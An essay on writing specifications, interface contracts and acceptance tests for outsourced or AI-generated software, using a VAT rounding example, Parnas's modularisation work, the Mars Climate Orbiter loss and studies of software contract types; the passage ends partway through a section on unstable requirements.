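# Specifications and acceptance tests for delegated software, from outsourcing to coding agents

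## What it takes to check software that someone else wrote

Delegated software is software that a supplier writes for a client. The supplier may be a software firm, a freelancer or an AI system. In every case the client has to decide whether to accept, and usually pay for, code it may not be able to read.

Companies that outsourced their programming used three methods to help them check the work. They divided large systems into modules that different suppliers could build. They wrote interface specifications, which stated what each module could rely on from the others. And they made payment depend on acceptance tests that both sides agreed on in advance. People who delegate programming to AI systems now use the same methods, sometimes under new names.

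Most outsourcing contracts are either fixed-price, where the client pays an agreed sum for a specified result, or time-and-materials, where the client pays for the hours worked. A fixed price makes little sense without a definition of "finished", and a client who pays by the hour also needs one to know when to stop paying.

A coding agent is an AI system that plans work, writes code, runs it, checks the results and revises, over many steps and with little human intervention. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives GitHub Copilot's coding agent and Claude Code as examples. Earlier AI tools suggested a line or a short block of code, and the developer reviewed each suggestion before accepting it. A developer using an agent supervises it at most, and when "vibe coding" accepts its code with little or no review. The user of an agent is therefore in roughly the position of a client who outsources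 software development.

### Why looking at the software is not enough

Boehm (1983), in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, wrote that managers have trouble seeing how far a programmer has got because of software's "lack of tangible products". Drawing on projects at TRW, the American defence contractor where he worked, he compared the manager to someone who has sent a programmer into a dark tunnel and occasionally hears the programmer call out that they are 90% or 98% through. Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, quoted a student whose project tended to report to its customer that it was 90% complete when it was half done.

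The finished program is also hard to judge. A demonstration shows only how it behaves on the chosen inputs, and an invoice with a wrong total looks like any other invoice. Reading the code takes time and the skill that many clients hired the supplier to provide. Lahiri argues that AI makes the problem worse because generated code looks right, compiles and often passes a few tests, so its errors are harder to spot than a human programmer's, and because it arrives faster than people can review it.

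So the client needs narrower questions than "is this good work?". A specification is a written statement of the behaviour the software must show. A test runs the software on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. With both, the client can get a yes-or-no answer to whether the program returned the expected output for that input. Without a specification, Boehm wrote, testing is impossible "because there is nothing to test against", and the client has no clear statement of what it will get.

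A written requirement helps only if someone could show that the software fails to meet it. Boehm's 1979 paper contrasts untestable requirements with testable ones. It replaces "real-time response to status queries" with limits of 2 seconds for one type of query, 10 seconds for another and 2 minutes for a third, which a client can check with a stopwatch. It replaces "adequate" memory for growth with an extra 25%. The paper also repeats W. A. Hosier's 1961 warning against requirements such as "The program shall satisfactorily process all input traffic presented to it". Boehm then reviewed 50 term papers in which his students described recent projects around Los Angeles, and judged that people ignored such lessons about half the time. One team's specification still contained phrases like "appropriate response" after a design review that took weeks, and another team wrote its specification after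 it had finished the program.

### One line of specification, two programs

Even a requirement with numbers in it can be ambiguous. Suppose a British business commissions an invoice module that must "add 20% tax, rounded to the penny". Two competent suppliers could read this requirement carefully and build different modules. One might round the tax on each line of the invoice and then add up the rounded amounts, while the other might add up the lines and round the tax once.

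The per-line and per-invoice modules both add 20% tax and round to the penny, but their totals can differ. On an invoice with three lines of £1.11, the per-line module rounds the 22.2p tax on each line to 22p, which makes £0.66 of tax and a total of £3.99. The per-invoice module rounds the 66.6p tax on the £3.33 subtotal to 67p, for a total of £4.00.

Suppose the client's only acceptance test is an invoice with a single line of £1.11. The tax is 22.2p, which rounds to 22p in either module, so both return £1.33 and pass. The client meant the per-invoice version, because its accounts round once per invoice, but it cannot tell from this test which version it has bought.

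A one-penny difference can stop two sets of books from agreeing. A user of the accounting package QuickFile reported such a difference on a real invoice in a forum thread headed *VAT amount 1p difference due to rounding*. The user's customer had calculated tax on the whole invoice and got £415.99, while QuickFile had calculated it on each of three lines and got £416.00. The user asked whether this was a bug or a setting, and learned that the package was working as designed.

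A careful supplier might look up the tax rules, but they do not settle how to round. HMRC's *VAT guide (VAT Notice 700)*, the UK tax authority's handbook on value added tax, allows a retailer outside the special retail schemes to calculate tax by line or by invoice and to round each calculation up or down. Traders who invoice other businesses may also round the total tax down to a whole penny. *VATREC12010*, a page of HMRC's internal manual, explains that this is normally neutral because the same figure affects both the tax the seller owes and the tax the buyer reclaims. Another page, *VATREC12030*, defines ordinary rounding (below half a penny goes down, half a penny or more goes up) and tells officials to allow another method if it gives a fair and reasonable result.

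The option of rounding down also complicates the testing, as the arithmetic for three invoices shows.

| Invoice | Rounded on each line | Rounded once on the sum | Rounded down on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line of £1.11 | tax £0.22, total £1.33 | tax £0.22, total £1.33 | tax £0.22, total £1.33 |
| Three lines of £1.11 | tax £0.66, total £3.99 | tax £0.67, total £4.00 | tax £0.66, total £3.99 |
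| Three lines of £1.13 | tax £0.69, total £4.08 | tax £0.68, total £4.07 | tax £0.67, total £4.06 |

The client who wants £4.00 can catch both unwanted versions with an invoice of three £1.11 lines. That test would not be enough for a client who wanted per-line rounding, because rounding the sum down also gives £3.99. That client would need something like the £1.13 invoice, and to think of it would first have to suspect that the software might round the sum down.

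### What each step can lose

Four things in this example are easy to confuse. The intent is what the client wants the software to do in use, whether or not anyone has written it down. Here, the client wants totals that match its accounts. The specification is the one line of English, the code is whichever module the supplier delivers, and the test is the single-line invoice and its expected total of £1.33. Details can be lost between each of these and the next.

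When people write a specification, they leave out what seems obvious to them. Boehm thought that simple omissions and errors caused trouble less often than "ambiguities which look definitive", which nobody discovers until much later. Lahiri gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4.

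More exact language is a partial remedy. In the 1979 paper Boehm distinguished informal specifications in ordinary prose, formatted ones with a standard syntax, and formal ones in mathematical notation. Formal specifications remove nearly all ambiguity, but they take expertise and time to write, so he recommended them mainly where requirements are stable and faults are intolerable. They also don't guarantee that the author wrote down the right thing. Lahiri reports an example that the language model GPT-4 wrote in Dafny, a language that lets a machine prove whether code meets its specification. It specified a program that returns the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists and forbade duplicates in the result. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong", but an automated check then found that a program could satisfy it by always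 returning an empty list.

What the customer wants also changes while the supplier works. Boehm cites IBM's Santa Teresa software organisation, where an average project's requirements changed by 25% during development, even though IBM set them itself.

A supplier turning a specification into code can make ordinary mistakes, and it must also choose an interpretation wherever the specification allows several. According to Lahiri, human developers resolve such ambiguities through conversation and knowledge of the field, while language models rely on statistical patterns in their training data. This contrast is probably too sharp, since an agent can ask a question and a hurried contractor can guess. The client may never notice the choice, whether a person or a model made it.

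Tests capture less than the specification does, mostly because they cover only finitely many inputs. A module that returned £1.33 for every invoice would pass the single-line test too. A mathematical proof can cover all possible inputs, but it compares the code with the specification, so any errors in the specification remain.

A little notation makes the relation clearer. Let U be the set of programs the client would be content with, S the set of programs that satisfy the specification, and T the set that pass the tests. If the specification demands nothing the client does not want, and the tests demand nothing beyond the specification, then

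U ⊆ S ⊆ T.

The per-line module is in S but not in U, and the module that always returns £1.33 is in T but not in S. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) uses the first half of this relation for programs in Ansible, a tool for configuring computers. It treats a specification as the set of programs that satisfy it, and expects that set to include programs the user did not have in mind. It also points out that nobody can find the gap between S and U by comparing the specification with the user's description, because anything the description made clear should already be in the specification.

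In less favourable cases, the specification demands the wrong thing, so some or all of the programs in U fail it. A supplier can then follow it faithfully and still deliver software the client cannot use.

### Verification and validation

To software engineers, verification means checking that software meets its specification. Validation means checking that it serves the client's intent or, in the wording of a National Academies report, that the system "meets the operational goals". Boehm phrased these checks as questions, which the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* takes from his 1984 article. The question for verification is "am I building the product right?" and the question for validation is "am I building the right product?".

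Both invoice modules pass verification against that one line of specification, but only the per-invoice module passes validation. Larger projects have failed in the same way. Boehm describes a team that did "a beautiful job" of structured programming on an order-processing system but had put too little effort into defining what the system as a whole was for. The system was more error-prone and frustrating to use than the manual procedure it replaced. He concluded that engineers are responsible for helping to produce an appropriate specification, as well as for turning a specification into a correct program. A supplier on a fixed price might reply that it agreed to deliver what the contract describes. That reply has some merit, and it is one reason clients care so much about the contract's wording.

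Validation can begin before the code is finished. NASA's software engineering handbook applies the term to requirements, where it means checking whether they define the right behaviour. Boehm argued for starting early because, on large projects, mistakes in requirements and design outnumber mistakes in coding, and every mistake costs more to correct the longer it remains. He recommended prototypes, and also draft user manuals during early design, so that future users could see in their own terms what the system would do.

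### Who knows the right answer

Every test needs an expected result, and testers call the source of that result an oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. Formally, an oracle D takes a sequence of stimuli and observed responses and returns true or false, though it may have no answer for some sequences. They compare it with an ideal oracle G, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer but which nobody can know except in trivial cases. D is sound if it accepts only behaviour that G accepts, and complete if it accepts everything that G accepts.

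For the client whose accounts round once per invoice, G accepts £4.00 on the three-line invoice. A tester who read the specification the other way and expected £3.99 would have an oracle that is unsound, because it accepts the wrong total, and incomplete, because it rejects the right one.

Some oracles need no specification. A tester can treat any crash as a failure. This check never rejects a correct invoice, but it accepts every wrong total that the module prints without crashing. A previous version of the system can also be an oracle. If the client has an old invoicing program, the supplier can run both programs on the same orders and compare the totals, though this risks preserving the old program's errors. Barr and colleagues write that when no such source is adequate, the last resort is a person who knows the informal expectations and the customs of the field. Lahiri likewise sees no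 oracle for specifications other than the user.

People are fallible oracles too. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, calls oracles heuristic devices, which help people make decisions but sometimes point to the wrong one. The client in the example has already seen one line of £1.11 come out at £1.33. If it then sees three such lines and a total of £3.99, it may well multiply £1.33 by three, find that the figures agree, and approve the module that does not match its accounts.

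## Modules and interface specifications

An accounting system usually takes several people or firms to build, and if each has to ask the others how their code works, the questions soon leave little time for programming. Conway (1968) pointed out in *How Do Committees Invent?* that the number of possible communication paths in a group is roughly half the square of its size, so ten people make 45 pairs and fifty make 1,225. To reduce these questions, someone divides the system into modules, such as one for invoices, and writes an interface specification for each. A supplier can then build one module without knowing how the others work inside.

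By the early 1970s programmers already agreed that they should divide programs into modules. David Parnas, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, noticed that the systems most often cited as problems were already highly modular. Textbooks recommended modules with well-defined interfaces but usually gave no advice on where to put the boundaries. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, explored that question by dividing the same program in two different ways.

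### A keyword index, divided twice

The program produces a keyword-in-context index, which lets a reader find a title under any word in it. It takes a list of lines, makes every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. The shifts of "The Old Mill" are "The Old Mill", "Old Mill The" and "Mill The Old".

One way to divide the work is by processing steps. An input module reads the lines and stores them in memory, packing four characters into each machine word (the computer's basic unit of storage). A circular-shift module makes a table of the addresses where the shifts begin. An alphabetising module makes a sorted version of that table, an output module prints the result, and a master control module runs the others in order. Parnas thought most programmers would choose roughly this division, because they had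 been taught to draw a flowchart first. The drawback of this division is that the modules share tables in memory, so whoever writes the output module has to know how the input module packs its characters.

Parnas proposed dividing the work by design decisions instead. A line-storage module holds the text, and only its own programmer needs to know how it is stored. Everyone else uses functions such as CHAR(r,w,c), which returns character c of word w in line r, and WORDS(r), which returns the number of words in line r. The circular shifter offers similar functions for the shifts, so other programmers can treat the shifts as ordinary stored lines. The alphabetiser offers ITH(i), which returns the number of the shift that comes i-th in alphabetical order. Input, output and master control modules complete the system. Under this principle, which Parnas called information hiding, each module hides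 a design decision from the others, and its interface reveals as little as possible about its inner workings.

He then listed five decisions that somebody might later want to change, and worked out which modules each change would affect.

| Likely change | Divided by processing steps | Divided by hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Different input format | Input | Input |
| Not keeping all lines in main memory | Every module | Line storage |
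| Packing characters differently, or not packing them | Every module | Line storage |
| Storing the shifts in full instead of an index to them | Circular shift, alphabetiser, output | Circular shifter |
| Sorting entries as they are needed instead of all at once | Alphabetiser, output | Alphabetiser |

The least obvious case is a change in when sorting happens. In the division by steps, the output module needs a completely sorted table, so it has to change if the alphabetiser sorts only as much as it needs to. In the other division, the output module calls ITH(1), then ITH(2), and its programmer cannot tell whether the alphabetiser sorted everything in advance or found each entry on request.

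Hiding decisions also lets the suppliers start sooner. When the program is divided by steps, the teams have to design the shared tables carefully together, because the tables affect the speed of every module. When each module hides a decision, the teams mainly have to agree on each function's name and the number and types of its parameters.

This division can make the program slower, because fetching every character through a function call takes time. Parnas suggested tools that would insert a function's code at the point of the call, which compilers now do routinely. His evidence was modest. A good programmer could write the whole index in a week or two, the alternative design had worked in an undergraduate class project, and he called his view that it was easier to understand a "subjective judgment". He also chose the list of changes himself, and a different change, such as leaving out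 shifts that begin with "the", would probably take about as much work under either division.

An interface specification can do harm by stating too much as well as too little. Parnas found that he had specified too much in his own preferred design, and he called this a design error. His specification of the circular shifter put all the shifts of line 1 first, then all those of line 2, and so on. No other module needed that order, and requiring it ruled out a shifter that produced its output alphabetically and left the alphabetiser with nothing to do.

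### Modules as work assignments

Parnas thought of a module as a piece of work, not as a piece of code, as programmers usually do. In the technical report that preceded the article, *On the Criteria to Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1971), he called it a "work assignment unit" and pointed out that both divisions of the index could produce identical running programs while still differing in who wrote what and how much each person had to know. The hope was that separate groups could work with little communication and, he added, "little regret afterward that there had not been more communication".

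A harder trial followed at the US Naval Research Laboratory, where Parnas and others set out to rewrite the flight software of the A-7E, a Navy attack aircraft. Parnas, Clements and Weiss report in *The Modular Structure of Complex Systems* that they could find no sizeable product whose builders had used information hiding consistently. They chose to duplicate an existing program so that people could compare the two. The original was among the best of its kind, but it barely fitted in its computer's memory, and when certain requirements changed, engineers had great difficulty finding the parts to modify.

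Earlier attempts at information hiding had produced systems of 5 to 20 modules. This system was going to have hundreds, and at that size hiding the modules' internals became a problem. Maintenance programmers who knew nothing about the inside of most modules would have to search through many documents to find the module they needed to change. When the team worked without an overall guide, some responsibilities ended up in two modules and others in none.

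So the team wrote a module guide of under 30 pages, which every programmer had to read. It arranges the modules in a tree and describes each by its secret. At the top level, one module hides the hardware, another the behaviour set out in the requirements, and a third the designers' own decisions, such as the choice of algorithms. A lower-level module hides how to read altitude, airspeed and Mach number from a device called the air data computer. If the Navy fits a new device that supplies the same information in a different format, only that module should need rewriting.

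Some information could not be confined to one module. Diagnostic results about the hardware have to reach the people who maintain it, so programs that display those results may need to change when the hardware changes. The team marked the modules that supply such information as restricted, to limit how many other modules used them.

The guide changed little over several years, and newcomers quickly learned the structure from it. Parnas and colleagues still called their conclusions tentative because they did not yet have a running program. The project is decent evidence that engineers can divide a complicated system this way, but it doesn't show whether the result costs less to build or maintain.

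### What an interface specification has to state

Parnas defines an interface as the assumptions each of two programmers has to make about the other's program to show that their own is correct. Cunningham, in *Revealing the Secrets of David Parnas*, contrasts this with the narrower description many programmers use, a list of each operation's name, parameters and return value. Parnas's definition also covers restrictions on each operation's input, the operation's effect, and what happens when something goes wrong. It includes units too, and timing if another module depends on it.

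Parnas's 1971 report contains an early example. It specifies the line-storage module in two pages without describing how the module stores a line. Each function has an entry for its possible values, initial values, parameters and effect. The effect of deleting a line includes

LINES = 'LINES' − 1,

where 'LINES' in quotation marks is the number of lines before the call. If a caller asks for a line that does not exist, the module calls a named error routine. The programmer who uses the module writes that routine, since that programmer knows what recovery makes sense.

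Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, developed a related method in the 1980s that he called design by contract. A *precondition* is what must be true when another module calls an operation. A *postcondition* is what must be true when the operation finishes, provided the precondition held at the start. The caller is responsible for the precondition and the supplier of the operation for the postcondition. This division of responsibility helps a client with several suppliers decide who has to fix a fault. Eiffel can check both conditions while the program runs.

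Here is a specification in this style for the invoice module, written for the client whose accounts round tax once per invoice. It assumes a 20% tax rate on every line.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Operation | `price_invoice(lines)` returns `tax` and `total` |
| Units | Every amount is a whole number of pence; the amounts in `lines` exclude tax |
| Precondition | `lines` holds between 1 and 1,000 amounts, each from 0 to 10,000,000 |
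| Postcondition | If s is the sum of `lines`, then 5 × `tax` differs from s by at most 2, and `total` = s + `tax` |
| Errors | If the number of amounts is outside the limits, return `BAD_LENGTH`. Otherwise, if any amount breaks the precondition, return `BAD_AMOUNT` and the position of the first one. Return no tax or total in either case |
| Side effects | None; `lines` stays as it was |
| Timing | An answer within 50 milliseconds on the client's server |

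The postcondition states the rounding rule in a form that a program can check. The exact tax is s/5, which at this rate never falls on half a penny. The nearest whole penny is therefore less than half a penny away, so five times the rounded tax is less than 2.5 away from s. Both are whole numbers, so the difference is at most 2. Three lines of £1.11 give s = 333. A tax of 67p passes, because 5 × 67 = 335, and the 66p from the per-line module fails, because 5 × 66 = 330. At 17.5%, the UK rate in 2010, the specification would also need a rule for halves, because the tax on 20p is exactly 3.5p.

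Under strict design by contract, the supplier has no obligation to the caller if the caller breaks a precondition. The errors row also specifies what happens in that case, as Parnas did with his error routines. This is usually worth the extra work when there are several suppliers, because a bad amount from one supplier's module could otherwise produce a plausible but wrong total in another's.

The specification could still be wrong. If the client records discounts as negative lines, the module will reject the client's own invoices. The specification may also give some readers too much information. The supplier needs the exact tax rule to build the module, and the client needs it to test the module. The programmer of the module that prints invoices needs only the tax and the total. If that programmer uses the rule to recalculate the tax, a change in the tax rate will affect two modules instead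 of one. It would be sensible to mark the rule as one that the supplier must follow but other modules must not rely on.

### The Mars Climate Orbiter

In September 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite, even though its interface specification had the units right. The specification covered Small Forces, a ground program that processed data on thruster firings and wrote the results to a file for the navigators. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains that the file should have given impulse (force multiplied by time) in newton-seconds, but Small Forces gave it in pound-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of each firing by that factor.

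The firings were small adjustments that kept the craft's reaction wheels within their working range. But they happened 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, and the errors accumulated over nine months. After their last course correction, the navigators expected the craft to pass 226 km above Mars at its closest. Calculations after the loss, with the units corrected, gave 57 km, which was below the 80 km minimum the craft could survive.

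The navigators worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), while the contractor, Lockheed Martin Astronautics, ran the spacecraft's day-to-day operations. For the first four months of the flight, the navigators could not use the files because of format errors and incorrect data about the spacecraft's orientation. Engineers fixed those faults by April 1999. The units error remained, probably because a file can be correctly formatted even when its numbers are in the wrong units. Within about a week of starting to use the corrected files, the navigators saw signs that the data understated the effect of the firings, but they did not find out why.

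The project lacked an end-to-end test with a known answer. Someone could have run Small Forces on a firing whose impulse was known to be 4.45 newton-seconds, passed the file to the navigation software, and compared the calculated change in velocity with the correct one. The file would have contained 1, the impulse in pound-force seconds, instead of 4.45. The board found no sign that anyone had completed end-to-end testing of this software. It also found that the project had developed the interface specification but had not properly used it in programming or testing. NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009), a later safety message, faults both the programmers and the testers for this.

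The project even had an oracle to check the file against, because the spacecraft's own software calculated the same velocity changes in the correct units and sent them to Earth. The navigators did not learn of these figures until long after launch. The board thought that comparing them with the tracking data early on might have exposed the error. For the next craft, the Mars Polar Lander, it recommended auditing all data passed between JPL and Lockheed Martin for compliance with the specifications. In *Metric mishap caused loss of NASA orbiter*, Tom Gavin, a senior JPL administrator, likewise blamed the checks more than the original mistake, saying that a single error of this kind should not have been enough to lose the craft.

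### Behaviour that nobody promised

Programmers can also get into trouble by relying on behaviour that the interface specification leaves out. Hyrum Wright, a software engineer at Google, observed that once an interface has enough users, each of its observable behaviours will have somebody who depends on it, whether or not the documentation mentions it. Engineers call this Hyrum's law.

Suppose the first supplier's invoice module always responds in 1 millisecond, although the specification allows 50. The programmer of the client's web shop notices this and sets the shop's requests to time out after 10 milliseconds. Later the client buys a replacement module that takes 40 milliseconds. The replacement meets the specification and passes its acceptance tests, but the web shop stops working because its requests time out before the module responds.

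Parnas's correction to the circular shifter would not fully solve the problem. He wanted to remove the order of the shifts from the specification. But if the first version happened to produce them in the same order every time, another programmer could easily rely on that order without noticing. The designers of the programming language Go dealt with a similar risk by making the order in which a program visits the entries of a map (a kind of lookup table) unpredictable. A program that depends on one order is then likely to fail while its author is still testing it.

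The law describes experience with very widely used software and applies less strongly to a module with three callers, whose code the client can ask someone to read. Even so, a client who replaces one supplier's module should run both the new module's acceptance tests and the tests for the rest of the system with the new module in place.

### Systems that resemble their builders

Conway's article is better known for its claim that an organisation that designs a system will produce a copy of its own communication structure. Fred Brooks later named this Conway's law in *The Mythical Man-Month*. If two parts of a system have to work together, the groups that designed them must have communicated to agree on an interface. Groups whose parts don't connect had no interface to negotiate. A diagram of the parts and their connections therefore matches a diagram of the groups and their communication,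 except that a group responsible for several parts appears only once.

One of Conway's examples is a contract research organisation that had eight people to write two compilers (programs that translate a programming language into machine instructions). It assigned five people to the COBOL compiler, which ran in five phases, and three to the ALGOL compiler, which ran in three.

A client's hiring decisions shape the design of the system. A client who hires three firms before anyone has thought about modules is likely to get a system in three parts. Conway wrote that any way of organising the designers rules out some designs, because those designs would require communication between people who cannot talk to each other.

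Conway's proof is weaker than it looks. He conceded in a footnote that the claim might be trivial, depending on what counts as meaningful negotiation, and later recalled that the *Harvard Business Review* had rejected the article because he had not proved his thesis. The orbiter shows one way the match between a system's structure and its teams' communication can fail. Its navigation software depended heavily on the Small Forces file, yet the board found the navigators somewhat isolated from the teams that developed and operated the spacecraft.

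Later research supports a weaker version of this claim. Colfer and Baldwin's *The mirroring hypothesis* reviews 142 empirical studies of whether ties between people correspond to technical dependencies in their work. In studies of industries and firms, this correspondence was common but not universal. *Why do product and organizational architectures misalign* examines exceptions in 13 versions of a business program developed over 60 months. Its estimates suggest that dependencies without a matching tie between people become more common when the work is routine and when the engineers are in different places. Delegated work often has both features, so its clients have more reason than most to test each interface directly.

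Clear interfaces seem to let suppliers share less information, at least when component designs are stable. *Beyond the "Mirroring" Hypothesis* examined 100 components and supply relationships at three air-conditioning firms. Where a component's design was stable, the firms and their suppliers exchanged less information about loosely coupled components, which depend little on the rest of the product. The study did not cover software, and the stability condition is hard to meet in a new program.

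### Choosing boundaries before the system exists

A sceptic could object that all this advice comes too early to be useful, because people learn where module boundaries belong by building the system, and by then they have already handed out the work. Conway thought that the first design is almost never the best possible, and Brooks advised programmers to plan to throw one version away. Parnas recognised the flaw in his circular shifter only with hindsight. Unlike a client with a new idea for a product, the A-7E team had an existing program to copy and knew from experience that the Navy tended to replace aircraft devices one at a time.

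Parnas's method requires less foresight than this objection implies. He recommended starting with a list of decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and hiding each one in its own module. A client who doesn't know which payment company it will use in two years can still see that the choice may change, and can keep its details inside one module. The A-7E designers estimated likely changes from past experience, and held formal reviews to draw on people with experience they lacked. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, in *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution*, describe a broader argument from the academic literature that modular designs make later changes easier even when nobody specified them in advance.

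I find that reply only partly convincing for changes that cross a boundary.

The invoice module takes a list of amounts. If the client starts selling children's clothes, which carry no VAT in the UK, the module also needs to know what each line is for, so the interface has to change, and so does every module that calls it. If four firms wrote those modules under fixed-price contracts, the client has to renegotiate four contracts.

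A client can reduce that cost by waiting to divide the work. One supplier, or a small team in regular contact, can build a rough version of the parts that nobody understands well yet, while other firms build parts whose interfaces are already familiar. Once the rough version has processed some real invoices, the client will know more about which boundaries are worth putting in a contract.

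## What outsourced projects showed about specifiable work

After a client settles its module boundaries, it still has to choose a type of contract for each piece of work. A fixed price requires a definition of "finished", so the choice is a clue to how well the two sides could describe the work. If they can't describe it well enough for the supplier to estimate its costs, hourly payment is safer for the supplier and may be cheaper for the client too. A large collection of signed contracts should therefore show which software people thought they could specify in advance.

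Benaroch, Lichtenstein and Fink (2016), in *Contract Design Choices and the Balance of Ex-Ante and Ex-Post Transaction Costs*, compare the costs of fixed-price and time-and-materials contracts. A fixed price obliges the client and supplier to work out detailed requirements before they sign, and to renegotiate if those requirements change. It also gives the supplier a reason to skimp on quality. Under a time-and-materials contract, the parties can start from a rough description and refine it as users see partial results, but the client spends more on coordination and carries the risk that the bill will grow. On this reasoning, fixed prices should be common where a specification is easy to write and unlikely to change.

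### Five kinds of contract at one bank

*Ex post adaptations and hybrid contracts in software development services* (Fink, Lichtenstein and Wyss, 2013) examined 270 software development contracts that a large international bank signed between January 2000 and April 2003. The bank dealt with about 100 suppliers, and contract prices ranged from $2,000 to almost $3.5 million. About a third of the contracts did not fit either of the two standard types, so the study uses five types. The last column of the table gives the total price of the supplier's earlier contracts with the bank since January 2000.

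| Contract | What the parties settle beforehand | Number | Average price | Average earlier business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm fixed price | Full specification and price, with no changes allowed | 42 | $170,000 | $0.4 million |
| Fixed price | Full specification and price, with a procedure for changing them | 139 | $284,000 | $4.6 million |
| Mixed | Some parts at a fixed price, others at daily rates | 32 | $632,000 | $5.8 million |
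| Capped time-and-materials | Rough specification, daily rates and a maximum price | 14 | $321,000 | $3.7 million |
| Time-and-materials | Rough specification and daily rates | 43 | $324,000 | $7.1 million |

Two-thirds of the contracts had a fixed price, so in those cases the bank and its suppliers evidently thought they could describe the software well enough to price it. Only 42 contracts, or 16% of the total, treated the description as final and ruled out changes, and on average they covered the cheapest and shortest projects. Managers at the bank said they seldom ruled out changes because doing so required the most complete design. The other 139 fixed-price contracts set out how the parties would agree on changes to the specification and the price, so a fixed price at this bank usually meant that the parties had a specification good enough to start from.

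The mixed contracts made up an eighth of all contracts but a quarter of their total value. According to earlier research that Fink and colleagues cite, the supplier in such a contract usually writes the functional specification and designs the system at an hourly rate, then programs and tests it for a fixed price. The client thus pays to have the finished system defined before either side commits to a price for building it. This arrangement makes sense when writing the specification is expensive and uncertain.

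To test these patterns, the researchers scored each contract from 1 to 5 by how much it settled in advance. They then ran a regression, which estimates how each factor relates to the score when the others stay the same. Contracts with higher prices or with suppliers the bank had already used often settled less in advance, while those that listed more intermediate deliverables settled more. In the simplest version of the regression, five factors explained about a quarter of the variation in scores.

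Part of this result is probably circular. The study treats a long list of deliverables as a sign of low uncertainty, and ordinary fixed-price contracts listed 2.6 on average, compared with 0.6 for time-and-materials contracts. But a fixed-price supplier needs deliverables to tie its instalments to, while one that bills by the day doesn't. Contract type may explain the length of the list as much as the other way round.

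The bank also tended to give its strictest contracts, which ruled out changes, to suppliers it had worked with less. These suppliers had done about a tenth as much earlier business with the bank as those on ordinary fixed-price contracts. About two-thirds of the strict contracts went to international suppliers, compared with one in seven of the ordinary ones. A supplier that has already won a job can overcharge for changes, because the client can't easily take half-finished work elsewhere, and the bank seems to have protected itself by allowing none. So a client may use a strict contract because it distrusts the supplier, as well as because the work is easy to specify.

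### Why larger projects tended towards hourly payment

Fink and Lichtenstein looked more closely at the effect of size in *Why Project Size Matters for Contract Choice in Software Development Outsourcing* (2014). They used 237 contracts, 180 fixed-price and 57 time-and-materials, apparently from the same bank but without the mixed contracts. More expensive projects were more likely to be time-and-materials, but longer projects were not after they controlled for price.

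They attribute this to large projects being harder to describe. Each new function can interact with those already in the system, so the possible interactions multiply much as Conway's communication paths did. They measured a contract's detail by dividing its number of milestones (agreed points for payments, deliveries or progress checks) by its price in thousands of dollars. Contracts with less detail on this measure were more likely to be time-and-materials. Once the analysis included detail and the supplier's history with the bank, price no longer had a detectable effect of its own.

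This measure divides the number of milestones by the contract price in thousands of dollars. A contract with four milestones therefore scores 0.04 if the price is $100,000 and 0.004 if it is $1 million. Expensive projects would tend to score low on detail even if suppliers described them just as carefully.

The study's finding about detail in expensive projects holds up better. Those with a lot of detail were more likely than the others to get a fixed price, even when the researchers measured detail by the plain number of milestones. One of the bank's large fixed-price contracts was for improving an existing system. Like the A-7E team, the parties had a working program to describe, which made the detail relatively easy to produce. Size seems to matter mainly because larger projects are harder to describe well, so a client who can easily produce a good description need not avoid a fixed price.

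Evidence from suppliers is more mixed. Fink and Lichtenstein summarise a 2003 study by Gopal and colleagues of 93 offshore projects at a leading Indian supplier, 59% of which had a fixed price. Time-and-materials contracts were more common for larger projects and for those with uncertain requirements, and the effect of size remained after the researchers accounted for uncertainty. This fits the bank's pattern, but Gopal and Sivaramakrishnan later analysed 93 projects from the supplier's point of view and concluded that the supplier preferred fixed prices for larger and longer projects. *The Power of Renegotiation and Monitoring in Software Outsourcing* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2021) attributes this preference to "information rent", the extra profit a supplier can make because it knows more than its client, for instance about its own costs. A signed contract may therefore reflect a compromise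 between parties who wanted different things rather than a shared judgement about the specification.

### What it takes to explain the work

Specifications cost the client money even when the supplier writes them. Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl studied clients' extra costs when they send software projects to India. Benaroch and colleagues draw on that work to describe two ways of getting the client's knowledge into a specification. The client can teach the supplier's staff about its business until they can write the requirements, which may mean having them on site for a while. Alternatively, it can write the specification itself, in enough detail that the supplier can work from it without fully understanding the business.

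Neither may be enough, because much of what a supplier needs to know exists only in the client's habits. In the invoice example, someone in the client's accounts department knows the rounding rule but may not think to mention it to a programmer. The supplier is unlikely to notice what is missing if the client writes the specification alone, but its staff might see someone apply the rule if they spend a week in the accounts department.

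Hourly payment lets the parties put off some of this writing. Benaroch and colleagues analysed 210 contracts from a large European bank, possibly the same one again, and counted the provisions in each. A preference for time-and-materials payment cancelled out the effect of uncertainty on the number of provisions. Clients and suppliers seem to have treated hourly payment as a substitute for written planning, accepting more supervision later.

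### Unstable requirements under both kinds of contract

In *The Asymmetric Benefits of Relational Governance*, Gopal and Koka studied 105 completed projects, 61 fixed-price and 44 time-and-materials, at a Bangalore software firm with about 5,000 employees. Project managers answered four questions about how unstable the requirements had been, and their average answers did not differ significantly between the two groups. If clients had reserved fixed prices for work they could specify, the fixed-price projects should have had more stable requirements.

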